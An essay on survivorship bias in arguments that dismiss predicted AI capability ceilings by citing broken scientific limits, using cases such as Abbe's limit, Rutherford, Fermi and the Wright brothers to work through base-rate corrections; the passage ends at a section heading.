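# Survivorship bias in using broken scientific limits to dismiss predicted AI ceilings

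## The argument from broken limits and what survivorship bias is

Survivorship bias is the error of judging a whole group from the members that passed some filter. It occurs wherever failures leave fewer traces than successes. The average return of today's investment funds, for instance, looks better than it should because the worst funds have closed and dropped out of the figures. Arguments about what science and technology will never do have the same weakness. In debates about artificial intelligence, one such argument has become a stock reply to predictions that AI will stop short of some level. It holds that experts have announced limits before, and those limits were broken.

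Predictions of that kind are easy to find. In March 2022 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, published "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and he returned to the theme in Fortune (2025). He was attacking the faith in scaling, which means improving AI models by making them bigger and training them on more data with more computing power. OpenAI researchers had reported in 2020 that performance followed a power law in all three quantities, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Marcus wrote that he had always known it couldn't last. Many AI researchers also had doubts about the current approach, judging by the survey reported in Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*.

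A familiar answer is that experts also called the light microscope's resolution limit final. In 1873 the German physicist Ernst Abbe concluded that a light microscope can never separate two details much closer together than half a wavelength of light, roughly 200 nanometres. That is too coarse to show the proteins inside a cell, and generations of scientists accepted the limit as final, as Weisenburger and Sandoghdar recall in *Light Microscopy* (2014). From 1994 on, Stefan Hell, Eric Betzig and others developed ways to use fluorescent molecules to see details of about 10 nanometres. Hell, Betzig and W. E. Moerner shared the 2014 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

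People who dismiss predicted AI ceilings ask why we should trust experts about AI if they were wrong about the microscope's limit for a century. They usually also cite Ernest Rutherford on atomic power, Enrico Fermi on the chain reaction, and the doubters whom the Wright brothers proved wrong.

### The argument in steps

A *limit claim* is a statement that something cannot be done, or cannot go beyond a stated level. An *AI ceiling* is a limit claim about AI: it names a task that AI will never do, or a level at which its progress will stop. In these terms the reply comes to this:

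1. Experts have made limit claims before, with reasons and with confidence.
2. Those limits fell.
3. The AI ceiling under discussion is a limit claim of the same sort.
4. So it deserves less belief than it would get on its own merits.

The argument depends on how much broken limits should lower our confidence in a predicted one. In its weak form, it concludes only that a limit claim can be wrong, even one backed by a good physicist and a formula, and a single case proves that. This is a fair answer to anyone who treats an AI ceiling as beyond doubt because experts endorse it. It doesn't answer someone who gives the ceiling a probability of 80 per cent, since that person has already allowed for being wrong.

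The strong form of the argument concludes that limit claims are usually wrong, so a listener should heavily discount the predicted AI ceiling. This is a claim about a proportion, and checking it requires counting the limits that stood as well as those that fell. In conversation, people slide from the weak form to the strong one without noticing. The speaker cites a few broken limits, which show that such claims can fail, and the audience concludes that they usually do.

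The strong form is also circular. Strictly, a list of broken limits supports only the premise that the limit claims that turned out false were false. Applying that to AI requires assuming that the AI ceiling will turn out false too, which is what the two people were arguing about.

### Survivorship bias

In *On the Nature of the Gods* (45 BC), Cicero tells a story about Diagoras, a Greek with a reputation for atheism. On Samothrace, a friend showed Diagoras the many painted tablets put up by sailors who had made vows in a storm and reached port safely. The friend suggested that so many pictures proved the gods look after people. Diagoras replied that nobody had painted the sailors who drowned. Every tablet may have been truthful, but the drowned had presumably prayed just as hard, and a visitor to the shrine could not count them.

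The modern textbook example of survivorship bias involves Abraham Wald, a mathematician who worked in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University during the Second World War. In the usual telling, the American military found that bombers returning from missions had most of their damage on the fuselage, and planned to put armour there. Wald told them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit there had not come back.

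The story has been embellished in the retelling. Casselman's *The Legend of Abraham Wald* finds very little documentary evidence for its most dramatic parts, and Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice to the military. But the core of the story is sound. W. Allen Wallis, who worked in the same group, later recalled that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald assumed hits in combat were spread uniformly over the aircraft.

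The memoranda do contain a method. Wald's *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), a reprint of the wartime papers, includes a worked example with invented figures, in which 400 planes set out and 359 return with 202 hits between them.

| Part of the plane | Share of total area | Share of hits on returning planes | Chance that one hit downs the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
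| Engines | 27% | 19% | 39% |
| Fuselage | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Fuel system | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other parts | 23% | 27% | 2% |

The engines make up 27 per cent of the area but only 19 per cent of the hits on the planes that returned. If enemy fire hits each part in proportion to its area, the other engine hits were on planes that did not return.

To turn this into probabilities Wald first estimated *q*, the chance that a plane survives any one hit. Suppose that earlier hits do not weaken a plane, and that enemy hits caused all the losses. Then a plane with *j* hits survives with probability *q^j*, and dividing the share of planes that returned with *j* hits by *q^j* gives the share that took *j* hits in the first place. Those shares have to add up to the share of planes that took any hits at all:

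*a*₁/*q* + *a*₂/*q*² + *a*₃/*q*³ + *a*₄/*q*⁴ = 1 − *a*₀

Here *a*₀ is the share of the whole force that returned unscathed, *a*₁ the share that returned with one hit, and so on. The solution is *q* = 0.85. Wald then multiplied 0.85 by the ratio of each part's share of hits to its share of area. For the engines this gives 0.85 × 0.193/0.269 = 0.61, so a single engine hit has a 39 per cent chance of being fatal.

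Wald could correct for the missing planes because he knew how many had taken off and assumed where enemy fire had landed. Nobody kept a comparable count for scientific limits in general, so someone who cites the microscope knows that some limits were broken but doesn't know how many experts announced.

The filter here is fame. Hell's story makes a good anecdote because his idea sounded impossible, his funding applications were rejected, and he ended up with a Nobel Prize. Nobody wins a prize because a limit still holds, and no particular date gives people a reason to tell the story. So the usual lists leave out the limits that people have tested for a long time and that still stand.

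Optics also has limits that have held. *Note on the classification of super-resolution in far-field microscopy and information theory* (Passon and Grebe-Ellis, 2016) describes a theorem that an optical system has a fixed information capacity. A microscopist can get finer detail by giving up speed or field of view but cannot exceed the total, although the paper adds that nobody has properly analyzed the newest methods in these terms. There is also a limit on how precisely anyone can locate an object from a blurred image. Researchers in Vienna, Glasgow and Grenoble have used AI to get very close to it, according to SciTechDaily's *AI pushes imaging to the absolute brink of physical limits*. People arguing about AI are unlikely to mention either limit.

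The lists also leave out recent claims about limits, which are not yet settled. Only some of these limits will be broken, and omitting them hides how much of the record is still undecided. Any predicted AI ceiling above what today's systems can do is one of these unsettled claims.

### What it means for a limit to fall

Even the microscope is a less clear example than the reply suggests, because physicists disagree about whether Abbe's limit was broken. Physics Today's *Chemistry Nobel honors developers of superresolution microscopy* (2014) says that the limit "still holds" and that the prizewinners skirted it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) describes the limit as "circumvented", while the academy's more technical *Scientific Background on the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2014* (2014) concludes that Hell's method removed it.

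The disagreement makes sense once one sees how the methods work. Hell's, called stimulated emission depletion or STED, uses one laser beam to make the fluorescent molecules in a small spot glow. Abbe's limit governs the size of that spot. A second beam, shaped like a ring, then switches off the molecules everywhere except near the centre, and the stronger this beam, the smaller the patch that goes on glowing:

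*d*(STED) = *d*(Abbe) / √(1 + *I*/*I*ₛ)

*I* is the intensity of the second beam, and *I*ₛ is a constant that depends on the dye. When *I* is 99 times *I*ₛ, the microscope resolves detail ten times finer than Abbe's limit.

Betzig's method, photoactivated localisation microscopy (PALM), switches on a few scattered molecules at a time. Each appears as a blur of the size Abbe predicted. But an observer who knows that a blur comes from a single molecule can estimate where its centre is. The error in that estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of photons, so a hundred photons reduce it tenfold. The microscope then bleaches those molecules, switches on a few more, and builds up the picture point by point.

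Neither PALM nor STED focuses light more tightly than Abbe's limit allows. Bechhoefer points out in *What is superresolution microscopy?* (2014) that the limit tacitly assumes the observer has no significant information about the object beforehand. PALM creates such information. STED improves resolution because the dye's response is not proportional to the light falling on it.

A limit claim counts as *refuted* if it turned out to be false as stated. It counts as *circumvented* if it stays true under its own assumptions but people reach the goal by a route those assumptions don't cover. By these definitions, the microscope is mainly a case of circumvention.

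Abbe came close to saying so in advance. His 1873 paper contains the word "never", but Lauterbach's *Recognizing the diffraction limit* (2012) also quotes his reservation that the microscope's capacity was exhausted only as long as nobody brought in factors wholly outside his theory. People tend to leave this reservation out when they retell the story. In 1880 Abbe added that the theory did not cover objects that give off their own light, which hardly mattered while there were no "microscopic fireflies". He was wrong about the physics, because diffraction blurs glowing objects too. But fluorescent molecules are a fair approximation to microscopic fireflies, and researchers later got past the limit by switching them on and off.

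Some specialists would not simply call Abbe's limit broken. Passon and Grebe-Ellis split it into three claims: that a microscope image is the object smeared by a fixed blur, that the blur's cut-off frequency sets the finest visible detail, and that this cut-off has the value Abbe gave. On their reading, STED refutes only the claim about the value, while the assumption of a fixed blur does not apply to PALM. Hell maintained that Abbe's rule is broken, as *Far-field fluorescence microscopy beyond the diffraction limit* (2007) records. His test was whether one can tell apart the molecules in a dense feature smaller than the limit.

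The distinction matters for AI because predicted ceilings also come with assumptions. The claim that current models are a dead end for human-level intelligence applies only to current models. If a different design gets there, the researchers who made the claim will have been right, but anyone who heard it as "AI will not reach human level" will have been badly misled. Live Science went on to mention reasoning models, which spend more time and computing power on each problem, as a sign that progress was not dead. Whether a ceiling was refuted or circumvented matters for grading the experts, but mostly doesn't matter for deciding how to prepare for AI.

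A limit has *held* if nobody has refuted or circumvented it so far. Abbe's limit had held in 1950 and in 1990, before techniques such as STED and PALM circumvented it. From the 1950s on, physicists argued that brighter images could in principle carry resolution past the limit, but Bechhoefer notes that in practice they never got beyond rudimentary demonstrations. With those earlier techniques, the smallest visible detail shrinks only as the fourth root of the number of photons, so halving it takes sixteen times as many photons, compared with about four times as many for STED or PALM. An observer in 1990 could have cited forty years of failed attempts as evidence that Abbe was right.

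### How often, and how soon

To turn anecdotes into a sensible discount on limit claims, one needs a *base rate*, which is the share of all limit claims of a given kind that people overcame within a given time. The past cases used to calculate it are the *reference class*, and the phrase "a limit claim of the same sort" skips the step of choosing one. Abbe's limit was derived from a theory of how light forms an image. Marcus's prediction had no comparable derivation and rested on a judgement about whether a measured trend would continue and whether the measurements captured what mattered. The microscope example alone can't show whether predictions like Marcus's fail more or less often than limits derived from physics. If they fail more often, the example understates the case against AI ceilings, and if they fail less often, it overstates that case.

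The definition includes time because a limit that eventually falls may still hold throughout the period people are planning for. Hell and Jan Wichmann published the idea of STED 121 years after Abbe's paper, and the first experimental results came five years after that. A microscopist in 1873 who dismissed Abbe's limit because experts are often wrong would have been right in the end, but would have spent a whole career without seeing anything smaller than 200 nanometres in visible light. An AI ceiling that lasts ten years calls for very different plans from one that lasts a hundred, even if both fall. The record of past limit claims therefore needs to show how soon limits fall as well as how often.

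## Anecdotes of scientists who wrongly said impossible

The famous stories about scientists who wrongly called something impossible can prove that such errors happen, if their details are right, but not how often. Case reports of a bad reaction to a drug have the same limitation.

A few of these stories recur in arguments about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could be disastrous, used three of them in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He was answering people who thought artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a human's) was too distant to prepare for. He argued that key technologies very often still seem decades away five years before they arrive, even to the scientists closest to them. The philosopher Toby Ord told the same stories in his book *The Precipice* (2020), and the computer scientist Stuart Russell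 has used at least one of them.

Ord wrote that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be sceptical of it, "but not to bet our lives against it", because their track record isn't good enough. That conclusion needs less evidence than it might seem. If experts who say "never" are right 49 times out of 50, it is sensible to believe them on most matters but reckless to risk a city on their being right. Michael Aird, who discusses Ord's passage in *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), strongly agreed with the conclusion but thought the stories supported it less clearly than Ord and Yudkowsky suggested.

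### Rutherford's moonshine

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. He was discussing experiments in which physicists fired protons at atoms. A collision might release much more energy than the proton had supplied, he said, but on average "we could not expect to obtain energy in this way". *The Times* reported his remarks on 12 September, and the physics blog Backreaction quotes them in *Advent calendar #23* (2011).

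Rutherford was right about the protons. Protons and nuclei both carry a positive charge and repel each other, so most of the protons from the accelerator that John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had just built achieved nothing, and the machine consumed far more energy than the rare hits released. But retellings often omit the words "in this way". *Overconfident Pessimism* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser, quotes a version in which Rutherford calls the energy from breaking down the atom "a very poor kind of thing" and mentions no method.

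Rutherford's confidence irritated Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then in London, who tried to prove him wrong. Szilard realized that a nucleus does not repel neutrons, because they have no charge. If a nucleus absorbed one neutron and released two, those could set off two more nuclei, then four, and the reaction would sustain itself. Ord writes in his main text that Szilard discovered this chain reaction the next morning, but acknowledges in a footnote that there is some debate over the timing and over how much of the puzzle Szilard had solved.

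Szilard did not yet know of an element that would behave like this. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported evidence of uranium fission only in 1938. Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in December 1942, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. Even if the idea came overnight, the power source took between nine and eighteen years. What Rutherford had said about protons still holds, and Szilard's idea got around it by using neutrons. The moonshine remark was false if Rutherford meant it to cover every way of transforming atoms.

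Aird thought the case less damning than it looks because Rutherford's dismissal spurred Szilard on. A reader replied that this makes it more damning, since Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to start the work that proved him wrong. If confident denials regularly provoke their own refutation, the reader argued, they are an even poorer guide than Ord and Yudkowsky claimed. Aird partly conceded. The reply is fair as a point about unpredictability, but it is less useful for estimating how often limits are broken, since most denials don't come from the world's leading expert and don't provoke someone like Szilard to disprove them.

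Rutherford may not have believed what he said. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford knew neutrons might release nuclear energy and deliberately played down the prospect to delay a dreadful new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also says he feared the release of this energy before the world's peoples had learned to live in peace. That fear doesn't prove deception, but if Jenkin is right, the best-known story of expert error isn't an example of mistaken judgement. Ord replied that a leading authority's public assertions still turned out to be untrustworthy. Aird concluded more narrowly that we should be careful with experts who may want to keep attention away from something dangerous.

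### Fermi's ten per cent

By 1939 physicists knew about fission, and Szilard was trying to get them to take a chain reaction seriously. His colleague Isidor Rabi put the idea to Fermi, who said "Nuts!". Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) quotes Szilard's account of what followed, taken from Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb. Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi why. Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons, in which case a chain reaction could perhaps be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means we may die of it.

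Less than four years later, Fermi was running the first reactor. Ord's main text quotes only the words "remote possibility" and puts the 10 per cent figure in a footnote. In 2017 Yudkowsky inverted the figure, writing that Fermi had voiced 90 per cent confidence that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The two figures are equivalent but give readers rather different impressions of Fermi.

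Aird pointed out that Fermi may not have made a mistake. About one in ten of the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a ten per cent chance will happen, and this may have been one of them, though nobody can tell from a single forecast. One reader objected that the public gets the wrong impression whether an expert forecasts badly or forecasts well and calls ten per cent "remote", so the difference matters little in practice. The same reader added that Fermi, at the top of his field, still thought failure far more likely than success, so most of what he needed to foresee the reactor must have been unavailable to him. Both objections seem to me good reasons for caution about expert denials, but neither makes Fermi's forecast a clear failure.

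Yudkowsky changed his mind about Fermi's ten per cent estimate for a chain reaction. At first he thought it far too low, because nothing in known physics counted against a chain reaction, and he suspected that Fermi was just playing the solemn doubter. Soon afterwards, in *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* (2013), he passed on an argument that every route to nuclear weapons may have depended on uranium-235, which makes up less than one per cent of natural uranium. On this argument, even the giant heap of uranium in the first reactor was effectively empty space with a scattering of uranium-235 dust. If so, nuclear weapons were almost impossible and Fermi's doubt may have been justified, although Yudkowsky still couldn't see why the figure should be ten per cent rather than two or fifty.

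Another Fermi story lacks a source. Yudkowsky recalled in 2013 that, about two years before the reactor ran, Fermi had said nuclear energy was fifty years off, if it was possible at all. Yudkowsky repeated the story in 2017 and admitted that he had not kept the citation.

He also used the bomb as an example of a technology that surprised nearly everyone, since most of the world learned about it from the headlines on Hiroshima. Aird answered that the work was secret from early on. Even Harry Truman didn't learn about the American project until he became president, so the public's surprise shows little about how well people forecast when they can see what researchers are doing. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that AI research might be equally closed by the time the biggest advances come.

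### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The evidence for Wilbur Wright's mistaken forecast comes from Wright himself. In a 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, he recalled telling his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years. The brothers flew in 1903.

Accounts of Wilbur's prediction differ. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, he predicted that men would fly one day but not within "our lifetime", while Orville remembered him saying "Not within a thousand years". Time reports the thousand years as Wilbur's actual prediction. Wilbur was 34 in 1901, so fifty years and a lifetime are roughly equivalent, but the thousand years looks like an exaggeration added in the retelling.

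Aird suggested that Wright might have invented the remark to make his achievement sound more remarkable, embellished it in memory, or said it to vent frustration. These are speculations, as a reader pointed out. Frustration fits the circumstances well, because the brothers were leaving North Carolina after disappointing glider trials, even though one flight of 389 feet had beaten the gliders Octave Chanute tested in 1896. Sincere belief also fits, because back in Dayton the brothers were almost ready to give up aeronautics until Chanute invited them to address a meeting of engineers.

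Even if Wright meant every word, he said it once, in private, at a low point. The story is decent evidence that someone two years from success may not expect it, but weak evidence about the considered public statements that people usually mean by expert opinion.

### Newcomb and Kelvin on flight

The astronomer Simon Newcomb published his reasons, so his case is easier to check. In 1901 he wrote in *McClure's* that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's handiwork and carry nothing heavier than an insect (quoted in Futility Closet's *Down to Earth*, 2009). He set out the argument at length in an essay collected in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*. *They Wouldn't Believe the Wrights Had Flown* (Kelly, 1955), by the Wrights' authorised biographer, quotes the same reasoning from a magazine article of 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the first flight.

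Newcomb's main argument was that a flying machine gets harder to lift as it gets bigger. Doubling every dimension multiplies its weight by eight (2³) but its wing area by only four (2²), so each square foot of wing has to support twice as much. A machine small enough to fit in a watch-case might carry a button, but each larger version would have less lift to spare, and Newcomb doubted that any could carry a man.

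The law is correct, but it compares machines built to the same design. Alexander Graham Bell had pointed out that an inventor could change the design instead of enlarging it, and Newcomb agreed that his law didn't cover this. That concession undermined most of his argument, because the law doesn't determine how large the first workable design has to be. Newcomb also asked how a pilot could land, since an aeroplane that slows down begins to fall, but glider pilots had been landing without engines for years.

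He nevertheless considered his demonstration as complete as that of any physical fact could be. He limited it to "known substances, known forms of machinery, and known forms of force", and to practicable machines that could carry people long distances. A material a hundred times as strong as steel might change matters, he wrote, and only a bold prophet would set limits to what science might discover. These qualifications would have saved his claim if the Wrights had needed a new material or a new force, but they used wood, cloth, wire and a petrol engine. By October 1905 Wilbur could fly 24 miles, so the claim as stated was refuted within two years.

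Newcomb was answering an argument from broken limits. Optimists reasoned, in his paraphrase, that people had learned to telegraph under the oceans and would therefore learn to fly. He replied that anyone who draws conclusions from past successes should look at the conditions on which those successes depended. He also reminded them of old problems that nobody had solved, and of squaring the circle, which mathematicians had shown to be impossible. His criticism was reasonable, but the optimists were still right about flight, so a flaw in the argument from broken limits doesn't show that a particular limit is real.

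Kelly believed articles like Newcomb's helped stop American editors from believing the Wrights even after they had flown. People who had seen the flights from passing trams came to the *Daily News* in Dayton to ask why the paper hadn't covered them. "We just didn't believe it," its former city editor told Kelly. Kelly was not a neutral source, since he was defending the brothers against the charge of secrecy, but the admission was embarrassing for the editor to make.

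The retellings soon lost Newcomb's qualifications. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, written a few years later, does quote his sentence about known substances and forces, but introduces it by saying he had called the flying machine "a mechanical absurdity".

Writers often quote the physicist Lord Kelvin alongside Newcomb as saying that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, usually without citing a source. In an 1896 letter declining to join the Aeronautical Society, Kelvin did write that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning, but he gave no argument for this. He was more careful, though still wrong, when he estimated that the Sun was about sixty million years old. Yudkowsky counts that estimate among the few errors of scientific pessimism that a smarter scientist could not easily have avoided, because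 it took new physics to show that it was wrong.

Ord wrote that the list of eminent scientists who doubted flight was so often repeated that it was a cliché, but named none of them. Yudkowsky linked to a list of quotations that gave no sources. Aird searched for the first and last quotations on that list. The first appeared to be genuine, but the first page of search results for the last contained only pages repeating it without a source. Two quotations are too few to show how much of the list is genuine, but Aird wouldn't have been surprised to find many genuine denials and many apocryphal ones.

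### The pessimists who were right

Muehlhauser, who then ran an AI research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded, wrote about scientists he knew who would agree with him that the future is very hard to predict, and then state confidently that some difficult technology was more than fifty years away. In the original version of his essay, he accused them of overconfidence. A reader asked how he could say that without counting the pessimistic predictions that had turned out to be true.

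Muehlhauser conceded that he couldn't support his accusation that the scientists were overconfident. Psychologists measure overconfidence by comparing how sure people were with how often they were right across many judgements, and he didn't know how the scientists' other predictions had turned out. He withdrew the accusation and added a note explaining the correction, a rare case of someone recognizing survivorship bias in his own argument and saying so in print.

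He still held that one cannot consistently claim to know little about the future and also set a firm lower bound on how long a technology will take. Suppose a scientist's middle estimate is fifty years, but the scientist admits that the true figure could easily be as low as 10 or as high as 250. There is then an even chance that the technology arrives within fifty years, so the scientist can fairly say "perhaps fifty years" but not "certainly more than fifty". Muehlhauser thought Wright had made a similar mistake by taking his own failure to see a solution as evidence that the solution was far off.

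Yudkowsky made a related argument in 2017. He wrote that people also said powered flight was decades away when it really was. But not knowing how to do something feels much the same whether the breakthrough is fifty years away or two, so experts say "fifty years" in both situations and the listener learns little from it. This argument could hold even if most pessimists were right, but it assumes that experts sound alike in both situations, and a few stories about Wright and Fermi are weak evidence of that.

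A specific reason can still justify a firm lower bound. One of Muehlhauser's readers gave the example of travel near the speed of light, where we understand the problem well enough to see that no practical engine comes close to solving it. Someone who predicts an AI ceiling needs a reason of that kind. But anyone who dismisses the ceiling on the grounds that technology is too unpredictable cannot be sure that AI will pass a given level by a given date either.

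### From stories to a rule

The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned such stories into a rule. Clarke's First Law, from *Profiles of the Future* (1962), holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says something is impossible. The second half is a claim about how often such scientists are wrong, and Clarke's evidence for it included Newcomb and Rutherford.

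Isaac Asimov later added the corollary that when the lay public rallies with great fervour round an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Asimov was thinking of pseudoscience, but his corollary is a reminder that scientists routinely reject ideas correctly, and that few of those ideas appear in books about the future.

Aird had the same worry about the stories in the AI debate. Four cases would be informative if someone had drawn them at random from all expert forecasts, but Ord and Yudkowsky had probably looked for failures or remembered the ones that suited their point. Aird added in a footnote that people could find four such cases whether experts were nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Ord, Yudkowsky and Russell also drew on the same small set. They may have influenced one another, but Aird wondered whether clear-cut failures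 were hard to find. Another reader answered that the average expert prediction of the twentieth century was probably just as murky, and that a critic can always find a reason not to count a failure. This is a real danger, which critics can avoid by judging the predictions that came true just as strictly.

Kokotajlo defended hand-picked cases on different grounds, arguing that they can be informative if the pool they come from is small. If there have been only 100 really important technologies, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are two of them, then at least 2 per cent caught almost the whole world by surprise, and the next one might too. That rate is high enough for Ord's purposes, since nobody should bet their life on a denial that is wrong that often.

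Kokotajlo's hundred technologies were all eventually built. A predicted AI ceiling belongs instead with the things experts said could not be done, many of which still have not been done. Rutherford, Newcomb and perhaps Fermi show that even the best-placed experts can be wrong about what is impossible. Estimating how often they are wrong would require counting their other claims of impossibility, including those that have held up.

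## What a selected list of examples can and cannot prove

Aird guessed in a footnote to *Failures in technology forecasting?* that people looking for four expert failures would find them about as easily if experts were right 99 per cent of the time as if they were right 1 per cent of the time. If so, the four cases that Ord and Yudkowsky used give almost no reason to prefer one figure to the other.

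If there are plenty of cases to search, someone can find four mistaken dismissals whether experts are usually right or usually wrong. Suppose experts have publicly dismissed 1,000 technologies. If they are right 99 per cent of the time, about ten of those dismissals were wrong, and the chance that at least four were wrong is 99 per cent. If they are right 1 per cent of the time, about 990 were wrong, and a thorough search is certain to find four. The *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other, is therefore about 1.01. A ratio of exactly 1 would make the evidence worthless for choosing between the two hypotheses.

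Suppose someone drew four of the thousand dismissals at random and all four turned out to be wrong. If experts are right 1 per cent of the time, this will happen in 96 draws out of 100. If they are right 99 per cent of the time, it will happen once in 100 million. The likelihood ratio is about 96 million, so four random cases would be enough to distinguish between these two rates. The problem with the four famous cases is therefore how they were picked, rather than how few there are. If the person picking them wanted failures, they are almost no evidence of how often experts are right.

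The significance of four errors also depends on the size of the pool. If experts had dismissed only 100 technologies and were right 99 per cent of the time, the chance of four or more errors would be about 2 per cent, so finding four would be strong evidence against that level of reliability. It would be little evidence against a reliability of 90 per cent, since about ten errors would then be expected. This is the sound part of Kokotajlo's defence of hand-picked cases from a small pool. Four genuine errors among *N* dismissals mean that the error rate in that pool was at least 4/*N*, but nobody knows *N*.

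Aird therefore advised readers not to change their minds much because of these stories, unless they had started out believing that experts are almost certainly right, which Aird conceded many people may do without noticing. Muehlhauser, whom Aird quotes, had seen the same habit in the debate about long-range forecasting, where people who think it works list forecasts that look prescient in hindsight and people who think it is hopeless list ones that failed badly.

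### Correcting a list for what people leave out

Some lists contain both outcomes. A well-read person who tries to recall every famous limit claim will probably name several that fell and a few that still stand. We can work back from such a list to the true proportion of limit claims that fell if we know the *retelling rate* for each outcome, which is the chance that a case with that outcome ends up on the lists people cite.

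Call the retelling rate *b* for broken limits and *h* for limits that have held, and let *f* be the true share of limits that were broken. Out of *N* limits, *Nf* were broken, and *Nfb* of those reach the list. The other *N*(1 − *f*) held, and *N*(1 − *f*)*h* of those reach it. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds on the list, meaning the number of broken limits for each one that held:

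odds on the list = [*f* / (1 − *f*)] × (*b* / *h*)

The first factor on the right is the true odds, so:

true odds = odds on the list × (*h* / *b*)

Suppose that 20 of every 100 limits are broken, and that people retell half of the broken ones (*b* = 0.5) but only one in twenty of those that held (*h* = 0.05). The list will then contain ten broken limits and four that held. Broken limits make up 71 per cent of the list, so a reader who takes it at face value will conclude that most limits are broken, when four out of five have held. Multiplying the odds on the list, 2.5 to 1, by *h*/*b* (0.05/0.5) corrects for the uneven retelling and gives odds of 0.25 to 1, or 20 per cent.

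These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Only their ratio matters, though, and it is easier to form an opinion about a ratio than about either rate. The same list, 71 per cent broken, is compatible with very different histories:

| How much likelier people are to retell a broken limit than a standing one | True share of limits that were broken |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 71% |
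| Twice as likely | 56% |
| 10 times as likely | 20% |
| 50 times as likely | 5% |

The correction fails for the lists that people usually cite against AI ceilings. Their compilers deliberately included only broken limits, so *h* is zero and the odds on the list are infinite. Multiplying infinity by zero can give any answer. This is Aird's footnote in algebraic form. Once a compiler has left out every limit that held, the proportions on the list carry no information about how often limits fall, no matter how many broken limits are added.

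### Why people forget limits that hold

People don't award prizes or mark anniversaries for limits that hold, and a limit that holds long enough stops looking like a prediction. Anyone who said three centuries ago that no machine would ever run forever without a source of energy has been right so far. But students now learn that claim as the conservation of energy, and few think of it as a forecast that came true.

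People also forget many limits that were later broken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* recounts one from 1823. Jean Louis Prevost and Jean Baptiste Dumas had failed to isolate the colouring matter of blood, and they wrote that their failure made it almost certain that nobody would ever find it. Forty years later, scientists had isolated haemoglobin and were analysing it.

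The physiologist Charles Richet revived this story in 1895. Writers in Paris were declaring science bankrupt, and he replied that history makes it unreasonable to call any scientific question permanently unanswerable. This was the argument from broken limits, more than a century before people applied it to AI. Yet in the same article Richet set a limit of his own, claiming that science can never understand the "why" of things, especially of the infinitely small and the infinitely large.

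Richet at least wrote about Prevost and Dumas. Nobody records it when an engineer says a part can't be made any lighter and a colleague makes it lighter the following spring. If small, everyday false limits like this are common enough, the retelling rate for broken limits as a whole could be very low too, perhaps even lower than the rate for limits that held. The direction of the bias therefore depends on the kind of claim. People compare AI ceilings with grand public denials by eminent people. For those, a broken limit makes a much better story, and *b* is probably several times *h* or more. For routine engineering estimates, it is hard to say which is larger.

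### From a base rate to a discount

Suppose someone corrects for survivorship bias and concludes that 20 per cent of comparable limits are broken within the period they are planning for. That base rate is only a starting point, because any particular ceiling has its own evidence. Bayes' rule combines the two by multiplying the odds from the base rate by the likelihood ratio of the evidence.

A 20 per cent chance that the ceiling will fall during the period means odds of 1 to 4. Suppose several well-funded groups have tried different ways past the ceiling and have all stalled at the same level, and that this is three times as likely if the ceiling will hold for the whole period as if it will fall. The odds drop to 1 to 12, and the chance that it will fall is 1/13, or about 8 per cent. Suppose instead that results have been improving steadily towards the ceiling with no sign of slowing, and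 that this is three times as likely if the ceiling will fall as if it will hold. The odds rise to 3 to 4, and the chance is 3/7, or about 43 per cent.

Someone who skipped the correction and started from the list's 71 per cent would get 45 per cent in the first case and 88 per cent in the second. The error from the list outweighs the evidence. A person who uses the uncorrected list and has good evidence that the ceiling is real will give it a 45 per cent chance of falling, while a person who uses the true base rate and has equally good evidence that the ceiling isn't real will give it a 43 per cent chance.

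Ignoring the base rate is just as dangerous. *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (Magnus and Callender, 2004) gives the standard example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A test for it never misses a case but gives a false alarm for 5 per cent of healthy people. Of 1,000 people tested, about 51 will test positive and only one of them has the disease, so a patient who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Most people who hear the example assume that the patient is very probably ill. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and physicians make it too.

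Someone who says an AI ceiling must be real because the evidence for it is strong may be neglecting the base rate, meaning how often predicted limits fall. The opposite mistake is to say the ceiling will fall because limits fall, which relies on a base rate, usually a bad one, and neglects the evidence for that particular ceiling.

It is also easy to count the same fact twice. If the 20 per cent came from limits that leading experts endorsed, it already reflects expert endorsement, so leading experts' endorsement of this ceiling is no reason to lower the figure further. Only features that distinguish this ceiling from the other cases should change the estimate.

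### Choosing the reference class

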